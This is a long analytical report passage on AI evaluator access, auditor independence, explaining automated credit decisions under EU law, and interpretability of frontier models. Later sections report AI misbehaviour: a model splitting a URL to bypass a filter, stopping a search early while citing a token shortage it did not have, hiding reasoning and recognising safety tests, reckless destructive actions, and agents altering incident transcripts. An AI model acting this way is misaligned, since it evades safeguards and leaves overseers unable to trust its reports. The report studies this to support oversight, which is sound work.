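METR's access also exposed a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described an overall factor above two as "plausible". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the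 models in use on 15 July was low, but said that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up was not false, but it was misleading, and only someone who could read both versions could show this.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI gives each team whatever it considers necessary for a particular evaluation, such as saved versions of a model, source code, training data or time with researchers. An employee can usually explore more widely. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

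Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Difficult tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If they did try, their reasoning would give them away.

This format goes some way towards meeting Cotra's complaint, since each claim could turn out to be false. But "difficult" still needs a definition.

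OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitoring alert for a week, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can publish the story only if it finds the records. Otherwise, it can say only that OpenAI refused an attestation and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company considerable control over the evidence considered most useful by Chiodo, the auditor who wanted access to people above all.

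METR's work at OpenAI is narrower. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description.

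| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with Apollo and others |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company equipment, office space and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Resources selected for each evaluation, which can include models, code, data and conversations with staff |
| Scope | Broad: risks, incidents and safety practices | Set topics: four claims for Apollo, one training run for METR |
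| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses |
| Redaction | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November assessment | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable; restrictions on using staff conversations |
| Right to disclose redactions | METR may describe them and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions and report a refused attestation |

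On paper, Anthropic's October terms are better for the evaluator in most respects. But Apollo's agreement lists in advance the claims Apollo will test, so readers will notice if one disappears.

### Why choosing your own auditor matters

Each company in the table chooses its own evaluators, which can bias the findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five of them each estimate how often a model fails a safety test. The true rate is 5%. Their estimates are right on average but vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An evaluator picked at random would report 5% on average. But the lowest of five such estimates is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. A company that could predict which evaluator would be the most lenient, and hired her, would on average get a reported rate of

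5% − 1.16 × 1% ≈ 3.8%

With ten evaluators to choose from, the figure would be about 3.5%. In practice, a company can only guess which evaluators will be lenient, so the bias would be smaller, but it could arise without anyone lying.

Payment adds a second bias. Suppose an evaluator hopes for another contract worth $1 million, and has a 90% chance of getting it after a gentle report but only a 50% chance after a harsh one. If the honest report is harsh, it costs her $400,000 on average, so she has a reason to soften it even if the company never threatens her.

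METR is in a better position than this evaluator because it took no fee from Anthropic. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse one. But access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can, because an organisation that exists to study frontier models has little to study if the companies shut it out. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

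### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to have their pollution audited but let them choose and pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

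Under the new rules, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was not just a few dishonest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution.

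The same incentive exists in AI. A company that selects its evaluators and can end their access has the same power over them as the factories had over their auditors, even if it pays them nothing. But the effect is probably smaller in AI. The Gujarat auditors were competing for small fees in a market where false reports were normal, while METR has a public reputation to protect and has already criticised Anthropic several times.

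The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the probe or the limit. Random assignment needs a large pool of competent auditors, and there may be only a handful of teams that can audit AI. The new system also changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show which change mattered most.

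Still, parts of it look feasible now. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a third party could choose which evaluator assesses each company. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's work with the same confidential access. This seems especially promising because it would also test conclusions that rest on redacted evidence. Governments would probably have to require these changes, because few companies would volunteer to give up control over who inspects them.

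### Ties between evaluators and companies

Social ties can bias evaluators, as money and access can. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

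In the November assessment, for example, a member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is about the best it could have done once the conflict existed. A rule against hiring evaluators for a year or two after an assessment would have prevented the temptation.

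METR's findings still have value. It publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, found the gap between the private and public risk reports, and told readers how much evidence was missing. A captured evaluator would not have done any of this. Evaluators also need expertise, and the people who understand frontier models best tend to know each other. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

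A government testing centre could in principle supply that independence. The United States has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It does not depend on AI companies for income, and it can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But when the department gave the centre that name in June 2025, replacing "AI Safety Institute", it described the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government. The department told it to work through voluntary agreements with developers and to guard against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. An agency with those duties may hesitate to embarrass a leading American company, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions can decline to renew a voluntary agreement. The centre also answers to political appointees, whose priorities can change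 faster than the science does.

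## Explaining an automated decision to the person affected

Someone refused a loan or a job by an automated system wants to know why it turned them down and what they can do about it. Their question is narrower than that of an evaluator inside a frontier developer, who can find out how risky a model is.

The explanation a person receives has to be true, and she has to be able to understand it. A company can build a simpler model that approximates its real one and explain the simpler model instead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such an explanation might attribute a decision to an applicant's low income when income had no effect on it. The same paper imagines a credit officer who receives numbers showing how much each of 20 facts about an applicant contributed to a decision. The officer doesn't know what the numbers mean and settles on income as the only reason. If a bank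 employee can't interpret these numbers, most applicants probably can't either.

Finally, the person affected has to be able to use the reason to challenge the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant whose lender cites a short credit history and high debt relative to income. The explanation is clear and may well be true, but it gives her no way to show that the decision was wrong.

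The kind of explanation that helps a person turned down by a bank also depends on whether she accepts the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse is advice on what to change before applying again, for someone who accepts that the bank was right. Contestability is for someone who thinks the bank was wrong and needs evidence to overturn the decision.

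### Shapley values

One way to explain a score is feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact about the applicant (a feature) raised or lowered it. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the de facto standard for this. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score the model would give with no information about her.

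To find a feature's Shapley value, the software adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score changes when the feature in question arrives, and averages this over every possible order. As a formula, the credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out *i*. *v*(S) is the score when the model uses only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change in score from adding *i* to the group. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

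Suppose a model uses only income and debt. Its score for an applicant is 0.30 with no information, 0.50 with her income only, 0.20 with her debt only and 0.60 with both. There are two possible orders, and each counts for half:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
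| Average (Shapley value) | +0.30 | 0 |

The credits add up to 0.30, the whole difference between 0.30 and 0.60, as the method guarantees. But debt gets zero credit even though it changed the score in both orders.

If the bank lends only above 0.65, it rejects her, and she reads that income contributed 0.30 and debt nothing. The model does use her debt, and a different figure could change the decision, but she would naturally conclude that the model ignored it. She might then not check whether the bank had recorded her debt correctly, or pay some of it off before applying again. The method always gives zero to a feature that never changes the score, but it can also give zero to one that does.

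The result also depends on what "no information" means. Most models can't run with the income left blank, so the software fills the gap with other values, often from other people's records, and averages the scores. If the bank compared her with everyone who applied, the starting score might be 0.30. If it compared her only with successful applicants, the starting score might be 0.80, and her credits would have to add up to −0.20. Both accounts would be correct, but the first would explain why she scored higher than the average applicant, while the second, which is probably the one she wants, would explain why she scored lower than the average successful applicant.

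A model with 20 features has more than a million possible groups of features, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. KernelSHAP does this for any model, while TreeSHAP uses a shortcut that works for models built from decision trees. LIME instead makes many small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs.

### Counterfactual explanations

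A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), this has become the standard approach in machine learning research for helping people understand decisions about them and change future ones.

The software tries altered versions of her data, keeps those the model would approve, and picks one close to the original. To measure closeness, it needs a rule for comparing different kinds of change, such as how many euros of debt count as much as one year in a job. A sensible designer also rules out changes she can't make, such as a lower age. The bank then reports the difference to her, for example by saying, "If your debt had been €7,000 instead of €9,000, we would have approved the loan."

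This counterfactual is much easier to understand than a list of Shapley values. It could also be true of the applicant in the worked example, even though her Shapley value for debt was zero, because it describes a score she could have got, whereas Shapley values divide up her actual score.

But there may be many such changes, and the distance measure determines which one she hears about. A bank could report that she needed a higher salary when a small correction to her debt would also have been enough. Many programs search by trial and error, so the change they find may not be the smallest.

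### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that used four benchmarks to compare six methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. The median correlations between the methods' rankings of the features were below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

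The methods often calculate different quantities, so their disagreement is expected and does not prove that any of them is faulty. It is still a problem for the applicant, because a bank can choose the method whose reasons sound best. A dishonest company can also use explanations to hide a biased model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research in which an adversary did this with harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

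Changing the model can also change the reasons for the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% the models shared none of the three. Running TreeSHAP ten times on the same model and input gave identical results, so the differences were not random noise. A bank could therefore replace its model, reject the same woman again and truthfully give her different reasons.

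Agreement between methods is more informative. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data and found similar patterns for loan length, loan size and the state of the applicant's current account. The patterns are therefore less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but the model could still be wrong about what they mean for repayment.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

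In one of the larger recent tests, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with the help of a model, and recorded 3,735 reviews. Participants saw the model's score, with or without an explanation based on one of eight versions of Shapley values. They then judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence.

None of the eight versions of the explanation made people more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. This is worrying for anyone who appeals to a human reviewer, since a reviewer who is more confident in a wrong decision is less likely to reverse it. The usual technical measures of a good explanation also failed to predict which explanations people found clear.

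Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people act as lenders online and decide on eight loan requests. Some got no AI help, some got only the AI's prediction and related information, and others also got one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations based on features did not improve accuracy, but counterfactuals did, although people found them harder to understand. In their introduction, Cau and Spano write more cautiously that counterfactuals "potentially" improved accuracy. The benefit seems to have come from people following the AI more when it was right. That is useful to a lender, but weak evidence that counterfactuals help anyone catch a mistake.

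*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. A biased AI can mislead people without any explanation, so the drop alone does not show that the explanations did harm.

All three studies tested people who review cases rather than the people affected. The person affected knows her own circumstances, so she may spot an error in her recorded salary that no reviewer would question. But she sees only one decision, so she has little chance of noticing a pattern across many.

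### What would overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations cannot, even in principle, show a person that the decision about them was wrong. Suppose the explanation method LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems absurd, and it may show that the model is wrong about some people similar to her. But most models are wrong about somebody, and this one could still be right about her. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. A 17-year-old who learns that he would have got the loan at 18 has found that the bank treats two nearly identical applicants differently, but the law gives it a good reason to do so.

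They prove these limits mathematically and did not test them on real applicants. They propose three better kinds of evidence:

- **Wrong data.** The bank has confused her with someone of the same name, and the model would approve her with the right record. To find this out, she needs to see her data and try corrected figures in the model.
- **Missing data.** She has relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, could produce early drafts of the essay.
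- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank could have trained many models with the same method and similar accuracy. If 70 out of 100 would reject her and 30 would approve her, then a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer her data really supports.

The applicant has the strongest case if the bank used wrong data about her, because it can hardly defend a decision based on facts that aren't true of her. Evidence that other models would have decided differently is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the bank's choice of model was partly luck. The model it chose may still have reached the right answer. Training the extra models would also cost money, and letting applicants query a model could reveal how it works. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't give people a proper way to challenge a decision,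 perhaps it should not automate that decision.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also get a copy of her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

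The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment settled much of what this last phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal. It withheld the rest because it considered it a trade secret.

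The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give it concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It can't just send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, and it can't refuse because the system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

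If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, such an explanation would help her understand the refusal but would seldom help her overturn it. Her separate right to see her data and check its accuracy may be more useful for that.

A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when access would reveal a trade secret. This compromise seems sensible, because a judge can compare the company's explanation with what its system did, and competitors learn nothing. But the process is slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company in this case had broken the law, and more than five years later the customer was still trying to enforce that decision.

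Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must seriously affect the person asking, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be of a kind that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, so an employer can't avoid this duty by having a recruiter confirm the model's ranking. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation.

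Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In July the EU postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, but it did not change the date for Article 86.

Applicants may still find the Article 86 right to an explanation hard to use before December 2027. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. It could also cite Article 111, which applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On that reading, a private company could keep an old system for years without having to give anyone an explanation. A court or official guidance will probably have to settle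 the point.

### Who has to explain

When a bank or employer screens applicants with a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the provider under the AI Act because it develops the model and puts it on the market, and the bank or employer is the deployer because it uses the system. Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the decision, so the applicant has to ask the bank or employer. If OpenAI used its own model to screen job applicants, it would also be the deployer and would have to explain those decisions.

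The GDPR puts the duty to explain a decision on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The controller is usually the bank or employer, but in the Austrian case the credit agency had to explain its assessment, even though the phone operator had refused the contract. A developer that sold finished credit scores might therefore owe applicants an explanation, while one that only supplied a general-purpose model usually would not.

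The bank may know very little about the model it has to explain. It could not learn from OpenAI's system card why one applicant scored 0.60. But since the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse, it would be unlikely to accept a supplier's secrecy either. The bank can still tell the applicant which data it used, correct any errors and run her case again with different figures. To rerun the case, it needs the exact version of the model that scored her. The developer may change or withdraw that version, so the bank should secure continued access in its contract.

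A model's explanation of a score it produced might not describe what determined that score. A bank that asked the model for an explanation would almost certainly get a well-written one, but could not tell from reading it whether it was accurate.

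## Explaining how a large model works to the people who check it

A credit model turns perhaps 20 facts into one score, so an explanation has to account for only that score. A large language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Shapley values divide a score among the facts behind it, so a developer would need 1,000 sets of them to explain a 1,000-token answer. These would show which words of the prompt mattered to each word of the answer, but a reader might still not know why the model recommended one drug over another. Counterfactuals are no easier to apply, because changing one word of the prompt may change the phrasing of the whole answer, and free text has no clear boundary like the one between approval and rejection.

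Agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands, are even harder to explain. A task may take hundreds of steps, and the model may take step 200 because of something it read at step 10.

If an agent deletes a file it should have left alone, evaluators and the company's safety staff want to know whether it misunderstood the instruction or disregarded it, because that affects what it will do in other situations. They can look for evidence in the model's written reasoning, internal activations and training data.

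### The model's own reasoning

The easiest explanation to obtain is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task, which anyone can read. But developers mostly train models to give good answers, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation that produced those answers.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it. The model's faithfulness score is the percentage of these switches for which it mentioned the hint. For example, a model that switched on 200 questions and mentioned the hint on 50 of them would score 25%.

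*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 Anthropic study which found that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged using some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher figures, but they depend heavily on the grading method. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning and 82.6% when an automated pipeline graded it, partly by matching key phrases. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that invited the model to agree with the user, possibly because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then invent an independent argument for C. A phrase-matcher would count that as an admission, but a stricter judge might not.

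Faithfulness also varied widely between model families. All the families were less likely to acknowledge social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is unfortunate because ordinary users often put social pressure on chatbots without meaning to.

The final answer leaves out even more than the reasoning does. *Lie to Me* found that models often acknowledged an influence in their reasoning but omitted it from the answer. A customer who sees only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, therefore has less information than the developer about what influenced the answer.

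A model may also write some of its reasoning after it has chosen an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that probed models' activations and found that some models settled on an answer early but kept writing as though they were still working it out.

These tests probably make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can easily follow a hint without writing about it, but if a task is too hard to do without notes, the notes must contain at least part of the plan. A monitor that reads the notes could catch an agent planning a long cyberattack even if it often missed the influence of a hint.

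This argument gets weaker as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning that models do write out may also be harder to follow. In June 2026 Anthropic described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models.

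### Features inside the model

Interpretability tools start from a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, and turn them into something a person can read. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and the number *f* in front of it, which is never negative, measures how active that feature is. In the standard version, training the autoencoder means choosing the dictionary and the activity levels to minimise

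‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

where *x̂* is the sum of features. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using too many features at once, and λ sets how much that matters. Researchers then look at the text on which a feature is most active and give it a name.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features called "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are interpretations, and a feature that is active when a model breaks a rule might also be active when it summarises a novel about a crime, such as *Crime and Punishment*.

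Researchers who already know what they are looking for can instead train a probe on labelled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time, but it sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result. Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on new kinds of lie than on the kinds they were trained on, so a probe that catches familiar cheating may miss a new method.

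*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that describes a model's activations in sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important tends to get a lower reward.

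The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, though. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models they tested. They also used independent methods to check their case studies. But a fluent sentence about a model's motives is easy to believe, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether it's right.

A better way to check an explanation is to intervene on the model. If a feature represents the suspicion that a task is a test, suppressing it should change how the model behaves. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it in April 2026, and the model became more deceptive. This result is fairly good evidence that the feature mattered, although suppressing part of a model can also disrupt it in other ways. The result also suggests that the model had done well on some safety tests partly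 because it recognised them as tests.

### The influence of training data

A third kind of explanation traces behaviour back to the documents that taught it. A model's output and its training data go in, and a list of documents comes out, ranked by their estimated influence on the output. The textbook method is the influence function. It estimates how much worse the model would predict an output *t* if the developer had left out a document *z*:

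change in loss ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇L(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *N* is the number of training documents, and the loss L measures how badly the model predicts a text. Each ∇L lists how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. If training on the document and training on the output would change the weights in similar directions, the estimated influence is large. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and corrects for some weights mattering more than others.

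For a model with 10 billion weights, *H* would have 10²⁰ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that leaving out one document changes the weights only slightly, and neither assumption holds exactly for a large model.

The direct check would be to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. A researcher can do this with a small model, but repeating months of training to check one answer from a frontier model would be far too expensive, and outsiders don't have the data to try. Many behaviours also do not come from a handful of documents. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so even a developer that knows exactly what it taught a model may not know what the model will do in a new situation.

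### The search for a hidden objective

It is hard to tell how well these methods work on a real model because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In the experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, Marks and others at Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective that they had chosen. The objective was to write whatever the automatic graders used in training would score highly, even where the graders were wrong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit to this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it.

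| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | All found the objective |
| One | Queries to the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the model's objective. They had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The training data included documents describing the graders' faults, which made searching it unusually productive. A company that gave a model a bad objective by accident would have no such documents.

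Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested automated investigators on another deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the tool that describes activations did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. This suggests that an evaluator could learn a lot from a model's internals even if the company refused to share the training data.

Both experiments are easier than a real audit, in which there may be nothing to find. An evaluator who finds nothing in a frontier model doesn't know whether the model is sound or her tools are too weak, whereas a team that misses a planted objective knows it has failed.

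### Interpretability before a release

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features and other tools in assessing Claude Opus 4.6. By June, it was running probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training to look for signs of dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested.

A system built on Claude grouped and filtered the transcripts that the probes flagged, and staff read the most worrying ones. Another Claude-based system compared the descriptions of activations with the model's stated reasoning to look for mismatches.

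In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into pieces to get it past the filter. The tool described the activations at that point as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another test, the model had to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after one search. The tool's descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left.

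A careful reader could have spotted both problems in the transcripts, which showed the split address and the single search. The activations also suggested a possible motive, which is useful because different motives need different remedies. Writing a rule more clearly probably won't help if the model understood the rule and broke it anyway. But displaying the budget more clearly might help if the model stops early because it wrongly represents its budget as nearly exhausted.

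Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. A description shows that the model associated its situation with an idea, not that it acted on the idea. The investigator's instructions add to the problem, because a system told to look for mismatches will probably report some that aren't real.

The results changed how Anthropic described the model. It concluded that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that the model's activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Without that evidence, a reader might have attributed the actions to confusion. Anthropic also fixed some of the training problems that the monitoring uncovered. It never used the probe scores as a training signal, which was wise, because a model trained to lower a probe's score might learn to hide what the probe detects while behaving as before.

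Despite these findings, Anthropic still rated alignment risk as low and released the model. In September it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, but it attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests. (The June summary had already used "low", so the two ratings may not be directly comparable.) Anthropic seems to have given more weight to what models had done than to what the tools found inside them.

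It is also unclear what findings from the tools would stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains about Anthropic's risk ratings in general: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But outsiders can't check these judgments against a threshold, because nobody has written one down.

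### What companies can't explain and what they don't share

No company can fully explain how a frontier model produces its answers. Anthropic's Amodei has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Interpretability teams once hoped to reach a full explanation by analyzing models part by part, but two of the leading teams no longer have this as their main goal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and instead work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress by experiment. The team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents in complicated environments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda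 named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

Anthropic's team set out similar priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in models' written reasoning, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and understand how training generalises. It chose these priorities partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and partly because Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents and explain them to the public.

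The change makes sense because a probe that detects cheating today is more useful to a safety team than a complete theory that might arrive too late. But researchers can only answer narrower questions with the new tools, and a regulator who demanded a complete explanation of a frontier model couldn't get one, because none exists.

Much of what outsiders lack does exist, however:

| What outsiders lack | Does the developer have it? |
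|---|---|
| A full account of how a frontier model reaches its answers | No |
| A reliable list of the documents behind a particular behaviour | No, except perhaps in simple cases |
| Error rates for interpretability tools on real misbehaviour | Only in part, because the true motive is usually unknown |
| The model's complete written reasoning | Yes, though some developers show customers only a summary |
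| Activations from a proprietary model | Yes, whenever it chooses to record them |
| The training data, or a detailed list of its sources | Yes |

Only the last three are failures to adopt transparency. A company can't disclose an explanation it doesn't have, but it could let an evaluator read activations or search the training data under a confidentiality agreement. The tools are often already public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code along with trained versions for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read the concepts in a model's intermediate layers, which they also released. An independent researcher can use these tools on an open model, but needs Anthropic's permission to use them on Claude.

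Sometimes nobody examines the model's internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the published reports on OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face contain no analysis of the model's activations. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

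Henry acknowledges that the tools might have failed on such a complicated episode. But better tools won't help the next investigators if a company keeps neither the activations nor a working copy of the model. Saving them requires storage and tight security, but no scientific breakthrough.

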